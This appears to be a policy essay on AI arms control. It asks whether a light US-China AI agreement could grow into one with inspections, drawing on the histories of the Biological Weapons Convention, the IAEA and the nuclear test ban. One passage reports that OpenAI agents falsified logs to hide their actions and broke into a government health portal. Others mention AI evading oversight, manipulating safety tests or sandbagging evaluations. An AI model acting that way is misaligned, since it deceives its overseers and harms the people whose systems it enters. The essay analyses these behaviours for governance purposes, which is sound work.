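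In late 1983, just after the first INF talks collapsed, the US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates. By the time the Soviet Union was ready to discuss inspectors, Sandia had built a full-scale site to test the equipment.

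## Whether a light agreement can be tightened in time

Sandia's engineers had about four years to develop factory monitoring before the INF Treaty called for it. Governments that began with a light AI agreement could likewise use its early years to prepare, exchanging reports and testing equipment together before they let inspectors in. People who want inspections from the start doubt that governments would let inspectors in soon enough, or at all.

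### How a light agreement might grow

Governments learn some of what inspections require by doing the easier parts first. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) draws on interviews with 53 experts about the annual reports that countries exchange on their biological research. A country's first report takes much more work than later ones because officials have to find out which laboratories it should cover. Many delegations said that preparing the reports had helped them understand their own country's research. A government counting its AI chips for the first time would probably have similar trouble, and its officials would need to learn how to complete a declaration before inspectors could check it.

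Hosts might also accept checks more readily if the checks initially covered only models that had finished training. Harack and colleagues suggest starting this way, then gradually extending verification to earlier stages of development. The initial checks would give no warning of a forbidden training run, but a rival would learn less of current value from old runs, and the host would see what the checks exposed before it agreed to more.

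The IAEA grew in roughly this way, but it took 25 years and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to get from its 1972 model agreement to the Additional Protocol.

### Fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a light agreement and has remained one. In the late 1960s diplomats in Geneva were discussing chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed banning biological weapons before chemical ones, and in 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons. Most armed forces thought such weapons had little military use, so governments were willing to ban them without checking on one another. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It provided for no inspectors, no declarations and no organisation. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of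 the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

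In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to send each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures. The forms now cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Members described the reports as "politically binding" and still disagree about whether that makes them compulsory. The Soviet Union filed reports that omitted its weapons programme.

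No more than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed reports in any year until 2021. The record is 113 reports, from about 60% of the 189 members, according to BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has four staff, and nobody is formally tasked with analysing the reports. The public can read only 31 of the 104 reports filed in 2023. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* describes a vicious circle in which so few countries file reports that governments see little value in them and don't file their own.

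### The collapse of the verification protocol

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, members set up a group in 1994 to negotiate a protocol with legally binding checks. By 2001 the group's chairman had a complete draft. It would have required countries to declare their main biodefence sites and certain other laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

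In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials thought it would catch few cheats, since a laboratory can make a dangerous germ with ordinary equipment and clean up before inspectors arrive. They also thought it would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's biodefence work. Biodefence researchers study how an attack might succeed, so their files show where a country is vulnerable. That September it emerged that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and had been working on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, both for defensive research. The United States had not mentioned either project in its annual reports.

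In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States believed the protocol would expose more than the country could safely allow and still detect less than the country needed. The draft's supporters disputed both judgments and argued that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports from Geneva by the specialist Richard Guthrie, describes the protocol talks as the most notable of several inconclusive attempts to strengthen the treaty. Some delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus, which CBW Events says is why the talks stopped.

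### The position in 2026

Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created the BWC Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its proposals on verification are modest. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes that members set up another group to develop possible checks and report to a conference due in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature. In August 2026 the working group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, suggested that members might put some of the decisions into effect in 2027 instead of waiting.

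By the end of that month, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, but none of it counts unless they agree on the rest. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section, and Russia and Iran had objected to other parts in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls also remained deeply contested. The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

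### Why the treaty stayed weak

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to strengthen it in 1986, 1991, 1994 and 2022. Some of the delay in strengthening it may have come from governments losing interest, which critics of light agreements often say happens when a weak treaty satisfies the public demand for action. But the consensus rule caused much of the delay. If each of 189 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a change, there would be only a 15% chance that all of them would accept it. With two members, the chance would be 98%. A US-Chinese agreement on AI should therefore be easier to amend than a global one, though each country could still veto inspections of its own sites.

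Members who wanted inspections also had little left to trade. The ban was already in force, so the United States could reject the protocol in 2001 and keep every benefit of the treaty. If the first AI agreement gave each side what it most wanted, neither would have much reason to accept inspections afterwards. Negotiators could withhold something, such as access to advanced chips, until the other side accepted closer checks.

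Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. Diplomats separated them from biological weapons around 1971 and negotiated for two more decades before agreeing on a treaty with routine inspections. Holding out may have produced the stronger agreement, but patience was not the only difference, since chemical plants are easier to inspect and the American chemical industry supported inspections. Waiting also had a downside, because Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran throughout much of the 1980s while negotiations continued.

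The biological treaty was probably better than nothing. CBW Events gives it a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. An AI agreement could likewise do some good even if it were never tightened, as long as governments didn't mistake it for one that could detect cheating.

The IAEA had advantages that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. By 1991 it had a professional staff and a Board that could tighten some procedures by itself, while the convention did not have even a three-person office until 2006. A light AI agreement would therefore have a better chance of being tightened later if it created a permanent technical body at the start and let that body revise some of the rules.

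### Two decades of seismic experiments

Scientists can also prepare for inspections before governments sign an agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, began work in Geneva in 1976, long before governments were ready to ban all nuclear tests. It concentrated on how countries could share seismic data to detect explosions.

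Its members tested their ideas on a growing scale. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements of earthquakes through the network that weather services used. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the tremors, which let analysts in different countries examine the same evidence. A third began in 1995 as a working prototype of a global system. Governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by then, and they adopted much of the prototype's design when they finished the treaty in 1996.

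The monitoring stations have since detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. However, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, it has still not come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Until they do, nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspections, which are the more intrusive part of its verification system.

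The seismologists' success is good evidence for early technical cooperation but little evidence on whether a weak treaty helps, since they did their work without one. They could also draw on an established arms control system, as Mark Daley notes in War on the Rocks. Daley proposes that an AI equivalent run short, repeated trials, which might start as separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. Chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what a monitoring system could detect, what information it leaked and how quickly it gave warning.

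### Whether AI leaves enough time

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by MIRI's Peter Barnett, lists 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

A state that refuses verification can later accept it, but better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until governments are ready for inspectors. A new president or a frightening accident could change a government's mind within weeks, but by then researchers might have published methods that made the inspections much less useful.

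Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 30,000 chips to train today and chips don't improve. MIRI's draft treaty would leave at most 16 chips unmonitored. At the slower rate, developers could train the model on 16 chips in the same time about seven years from now. At the faster rate, they could do it less than two years from now. Both periods are much shorter than the seismologists' two decades or the IAEA's 25 years.

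Delay could also make the eventual inspections more intrusive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, monitors would have to check how people used small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not solve this, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Meanwhile, businesses and the public would depend more on AI, and investors would have more money invested in further progress.

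Barnett acknowledges that no one can see a clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. But somebody could make this argument every year, whatever the state of AI, so a government can't use it to decide how much to sacrifice now. It is most persuasive for measures that require little sacrifice. Barnett also accepts that the plan is less useful to governments that would settle for much less certainty, for example by relying on companies' legal liability.

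Most of Barnett's immediate recommendations are light. Governments would track chips, protect whistleblowers, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and fund research on monitoring. The United States and China would exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their most capable internal models. Barnett would also restrict direct purchases of AI chips by small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would keep chips in places where inspectors could later find them.

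So the disagreement over starting with a light agreement is smaller than it seems. Only some light measures make inspections easier to introduce later. A chip registry begun now would preserve evidence that governments may be unable to reconstruct in five years. Most current reporting schemes collect no comparable evidence.

### Installing the equipment before the agreement needs it

Even governments that had decided on strict monitoring would have to wait for equipment. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable verification at a few key data centres in about a year, and wider coverage in one to three years of intense work. If governments started only after a crisis, they would have little technical verification during the most dangerous period. Faster AI progress makes this delay worse. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about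 twice as fast as before, and at that pace two years would bring as much progress as four did previously.

These lead times are far shorter than the political delays in the biological and nuclear cases. Governments could shorten the wait further by installing network recorders under a light agreement and postponing the right to examine the records. If the two governments later agreed to closer checks, inspectors could use the recorders' hashes to confirm that the old records were genuine, and could examine training runs from before the change.

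A host might resist storing a detailed history of its AI work for a rival to examine later, especially if relations could get worse. It could also destroy the records when asked for them, although the rival would know that it had.

### Agreed triggers for wider access

Negotiators could decide in advance which events would lead to closer inspection and write them into a light agreement. Governments would then not have to start new talks in the middle of a crisis to tighten it.

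| Trigger | Wider access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents cause a serious security incident | Investigators examine logs and interview staff | The host may conceal the incident, or the damage may be irreversible |
| A model can do most AI research without people | Outside testers and permanent auditors enter the company | The developer may make the model look less capable |
| Too many chips are missing from the records | Inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice | Poor records may cause false alarms |
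| An agreed date arrives | The next stage of inspections begins | A government may leave the agreement first |

A capability trigger is attractive because it could open access before anything went wrong. But the parties would need trustworthy tests from the start, so the light stage would already have to include some independent access to models. An incident is easier to recognise. If the United States and China had agreed on an incident trigger, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have entitled Chinese investigators to see OpenAI's logs, but Washington would have had strong reasons to argue that the incident didn't qualify.

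Whether access widens in time therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a trigger has occurred. If both governments must agree, either can block the inspection. They could instead let access widen automatically unless both vote against it. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions the following month, over Russian and Chinese objections.

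The sanctions came back, but full inspections did not, so the designers of an AI trigger would need penalties strong enough to deter countries from refusing inspections. War on the Rocks suggests one possible response to a violation, which is suspending access to each other's markets.

Rehearsals might make a host country less likely to refuse a visit. The Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group encourages members to try out verification measures voluntarily with the industries concerned. The United States and China could each do the same once a year at one of their commercial data centres, following the full incident procedure even though no incident had occurred. If a real incident then occurred, the host would already know what the investigators would ask to see, and a visit would look less like an accusation.

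## Whether monitoring or rivalry is the main obstacle between governments

A schedule for closer inspection is useful only to governments that want limits on AI. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, doubts that China wants them. In September 2026 he said on Fox News that Beijing had "already rejected" slowing the most advanced AI and that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Better monitoring could address Sacks's complaint about verification, but it would not change the mind of a government that preferred to race.

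### The case that rivalry is the obstacle

The sceptics start from the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) recounts that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) If that is true, the leading country would give up that advantage by slowing down, however well inspectors could check its rival. In September Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

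China has a different reason to refuse. A limit agreed now might keep it in second place permanently, and Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks any talks are complicated by China being close enough behind to believe it can still win. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

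An invented example shows why that belief matters. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but racing has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the two countries hold back instead, they avoid the disaster and can divide the 100 through concessions on other disputes. If both think the United States has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 72 from racing and China expects 18. The total is 90, so some division of the 100 would leave both better off. But if China puts its own chance at 50%, it will want at least 45. The two demands then total 117, which is more than the 100 available, so even perfect monitoring could not produce a deal. With these estimates of who would win, a deal becomes possible only if both governments put the chance of disaster above about 23%.

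The sceptics could be right if both governments are confident of winning and neither is very afraid of disaster. Their public estimates of the race seem to differ. Trump mentioned a lead of up to two years, while The Straits Times describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. Even Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown, has written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the winner takes everything. Chinese developers have so far followed American ones within months. If that continues, the leader has less to gain by racing rather than holding back.

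### Why a shared interest could stay hidden

Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues against the sceptics in *Harvard Kennedy fellow* that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. A government might want both countries to slow down and still race because it can't check whether the other is doing so.

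The table gives invented values for a government of this kind.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 8 | 0 |
| It races | 7 | 5 |

This government's best outcome is mutual restraint, but it should slow down only if it thinks there is more than an 83% chance that its rival will too. If the 7 is changed to 10, to represent a government that mainly wants to win, that government should race whatever its rival does. When confidence in the rival's restraint is low, both kinds of government race, and both will probably say they don't intend to slow down. Trump's remarks about brakes therefore do not show whether the United States would accept a limit it could check.

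Harack and colleagues similarly argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. They expect governments to be able to verify rules on data centres within a few years of serious effort, so even if Sacks is right about verification today, he could soon be wrong.

Wagman would ask the two countries to agree only on a few outcomes that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself without permission, evades oversight or helps somebody carry out a catastrophic biological attack. They would not have to agree about privacy, censorship, military AI or values. They would choose warning signs in advance and slow or pause certain kinds of development when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. Wagman's examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate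 safety tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips.

A pact to slow down only when a warning sign appears should be easier to agree on than a halt, because neither side gives up anything until then. But one of the warning signs may have appeared already. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, so a pact signed now might require a slowdown immediately. The two governments would then have to decide at the outset whether they were willing to slow down.

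Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Imposing those consequences may be harder than detecting the cheating. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which leads banks to treat them with more caution. Israel passed a law against money laundering in 2000, soon after the task force listed it. The United States and China are much harder to punish. If one of them cheated its way to a decisive lead, nobody might be able to punish it, so the pact would work only if the other side noticed the cheating before then.

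### What officials have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The Trump administration started again with less in writing. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The US government had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was published. The summit also created new boards to manage economic disputes, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the trade board left AI, advanced chips and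 military technology "outside the room".

Economic officials still ended up handling AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first of its kind and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Phoenix New Media's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then try to agree on the main dangers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* cites uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as his examples.

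Xi's visit to Washington produced written commitments on 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that the dialogue would meet again by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Greek site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not explain which incidents would count, what information each side would share or when the channel would start.

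On 10 November Bessent also said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

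Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", without describing them. Frudd also quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In a television interview, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader and does not mention military decisions.

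The leaders did put a different statement in writing that day, joining Vladimir Putin in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But Reagan and Gorbachev had used that sentence in 1985, so there was little left to negotiate. New wording on military AI would have needed definitions, and the officials may just not have had time.

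| Date in 2026 | What officials announced | Form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A regular dialogue on AI | Written statements | How far it will go beyond discussing risks |
| 26 September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements | Which incidents count, and who staffs it |
| 10 November | Exchange of testing practices | Speech by Bessent | Which tests, and how much detail |
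| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Remarks by Trump | What the guardrails are |
| 20 November | Humans involved in military decisions | Interview with Bessent | Which operations, and how much involvement |

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). By 5 December neither government appeared to have published any result, and it was unclear whether the session had taken place.

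None of these commitments lets one country examine the other's data centres, chips or laboratories. People outside government have proposed more ambitious ideas. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group to oversee teams of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would also review incidents afterwards. The proposal borrows its structure from existing talks between the two countries' armed forces. The Center for American Progress wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on AI after the September dialogue. Neither proposal is government policy, nor are the joint expert proposals on military AI published that month.

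### What each government objects to

Trump mainly objects that openness would give away a lead. He also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that American companies must stay at the frontier because they are the best defence against Chinese models, which he blames for AI-based cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent saw no conflict between this competition and the agreement on military AI.

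American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A government that thinks China is copying its models through public services would worry even more about Chinese inspectors who could see the code.

China calls the distillation charge groundless and accuses Washington of trying to monopolise AI. In July 2025, days after the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI, Premier Li Qiang warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an exclusive game for a few countries and companies (Cairns 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). According to Asia Times, many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the 2026 talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls further.

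Some people close to the Chinese government are less suspicious. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI and should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue.

Most of these objections would apply even to a monitoring system that leaked nothing. Trump does not want to slow down, and Beijing does not want limits that keep it behind. Sacks, however, objects to verification directly. Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of what they would accept. A complaint about verification can hide other aims, as it did in the test-ban talks. Officials who feared exposure could also blame rivalry, because it is easier to boast about a lead than to admit a weakness.

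### Why each government has little to report

Even a government that wanted to warn its rival might not know that anything had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

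The July attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty. OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, so the company's own records were partly wrong. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health data portal. The United States still has no federal reporting rule, and California's 15-day deadline would be too slow for a hospital in Shanghai that needed a warning within hours.

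China's gaps are different. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by a national standards committee, identifies the dangers of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express, the framework is only guidance. The binding rules that let regulators inspect training apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own research might therefore fall outside those rules during the period of most interest to the US government.

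Deciding which incidents to report is also difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A research accident may be the more useful warning, because it can happen before anyone outside the laboratory is hurt. But reporting it would reveal to a rival what the laboratory was working on and how well the work was going. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, so the tradeoff between transparency and security applies even to a telephone line.

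Governments could fix most of these domestic gaps without each other's permission. Neither rivalry nor poor monitoring stops Congress from requiring incident reports, and a government that required them would learn more about its own companies. Until then, silence on the channel could mean that no incident had occurred, that a company had concealed one, or that the government had decided not to disclose one.

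### What the United Nations can and cannot do

China prefers to work on AI governance mainly through the United Nations. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington was enough for global AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China supports the UN as the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 25 November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, as 聯合新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI* reported.

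The UN has two main bodies for AI, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and researchers to discuss policy. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, including the many that have no frontier developer but would still suffer from an accident. Neither body can inspect a laboratory, demand records or judge whether a government has broken a promise, and both deal only with civilian AI.

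| | US-China talks | UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The two leading AI powers | All UN members can join the dialogue |
| Military AI | Leaders discuss it | Outside these two bodies' remit |
| Warning of incidents | Agreed, with few details | None |
| Inspection powers | None | None |

China can support a larger role for UN bodies without opening its data centres, so that support is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors. American opposition to global regulation does not prove that the United States would refuse a narrower deal, since a bilateral agreement would not give other countries a say over American companies. Even if the General Assembly wanted an inspectorate, it could not force states to admit one. The Security Council could, but the United States and China could each veto this.

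UN scientists could still help by proposing common definitions of an incident or a dangerous capability, which the two rivals might find easier to adopt than each other's. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has already listed the basic elements of verification, including records that are hard to falsify and protection for whistleblowers.

### Precedents and the joint Chinese-Western paper

The United States and China have some experience of inspection. The IAEA inspects some of China's civilian nuclear plants and works with Chinese regulators that belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, suggests this as a possible model because technical competence and outside checks can partly make up for regulators' lack of independence. However, China chooses which plants to offer for inspection, and a rival would be unlikely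 to accept an AI agreement on those terms.

A dispute over company accounts is a closer comparison. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from seeing the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of national security. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could have removed roughly 200 of these companies from American exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December their agency said it had received complete access. Beijing gave way once refusing threatened its companies' access to American capital, even though relations were bad and the records were still sensitive. Frontier AI is a much greater secret than an audit file, though, and an AI treaty would need to offer something of similar value to that access.

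Researchers from both countries are trying to work out what inspectors or machines would check. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by Shih and eleven colleagues, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann from the West. They draw on past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries, starting by turning broad goals into checkable claims.

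"Developers will be careful with dangerous models" is too vague to verify, but "This company ran the agreed biological test on this model before releasing it" is specific enough. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

- With oversight, an auditor would watch the test or interview the people who ran it. Governments could start soon, but the auditor would learn things unrelated to the test.
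- With proof, the company would show cryptographically that the released model was the one it tested and that the result was genuine. It could keep the weights secret, but the methods are still immature for large models.
- With infrastructure, equipment in the chips or the data centre would record that the test took place. Both sides would need to trust the equipment, and somebody would have to install it first.

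Governments could also combine them. A proof, for instance, could spare the auditor from seeing the model.

Shih and colleagues present their work as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures. They say that finding acceptable arrangements will take testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper is cautious in tone and commits neither government to anything, but it is some evidence against the claim that the two sides have nothing to discuss, because Chinese and Western specialists were able to agree on a description of the problem within weeks of Washington tightening its chip controls. However, specialists who choose to join such a project are more cooperative than the average official.

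### What would tell the explanations apart

If monitoring is the main obstacle, a technical advance should change how governments behave. Suppose experts from both countries tried to defeat a network recorder and failed. Officials who already wanted limits could then begin to discuss them, while those who mainly wanted to win would find a new objection, much as the United States lost its enthusiasm for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once the Soviet Union began to accept them.

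Rivalry would be the better explanation if American interest in limits rose when China caught up and fell when the United States pulled ahead, with no change in monitoring, or if a frightening accident led quickly to an agreement that relied on existing monitoring methods. If both governments publicly accepted the same limit and then spent years arguing about inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear tests, monitoring would more likely be the main obstacle, though the argument might still conceal other motives.

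So far the evidence points more towards rivalry. The two governments have not agreed on any limit that inspectors could check, apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions. They have also been slow with measures that need no inspectors, such as defining an incident. But the channel is less than three months old, and bureaucracy could also explain the delay. If the governments answer the basic questions about the channel during 2027 and use it in a real incident, the sceptics' case will look weaker.

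Joint research on verification might be the cheapest way to test whether monitoring or rivalry is the main obstacle. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified verification methods as one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together, since the work need not make anybody's AI more capable. A government that wants restraint but fears cheating has good reason to fund this research, while one that intends to win whatever its rival does has little reason to, except perhaps to learn how the other side's monitoring equipment works.
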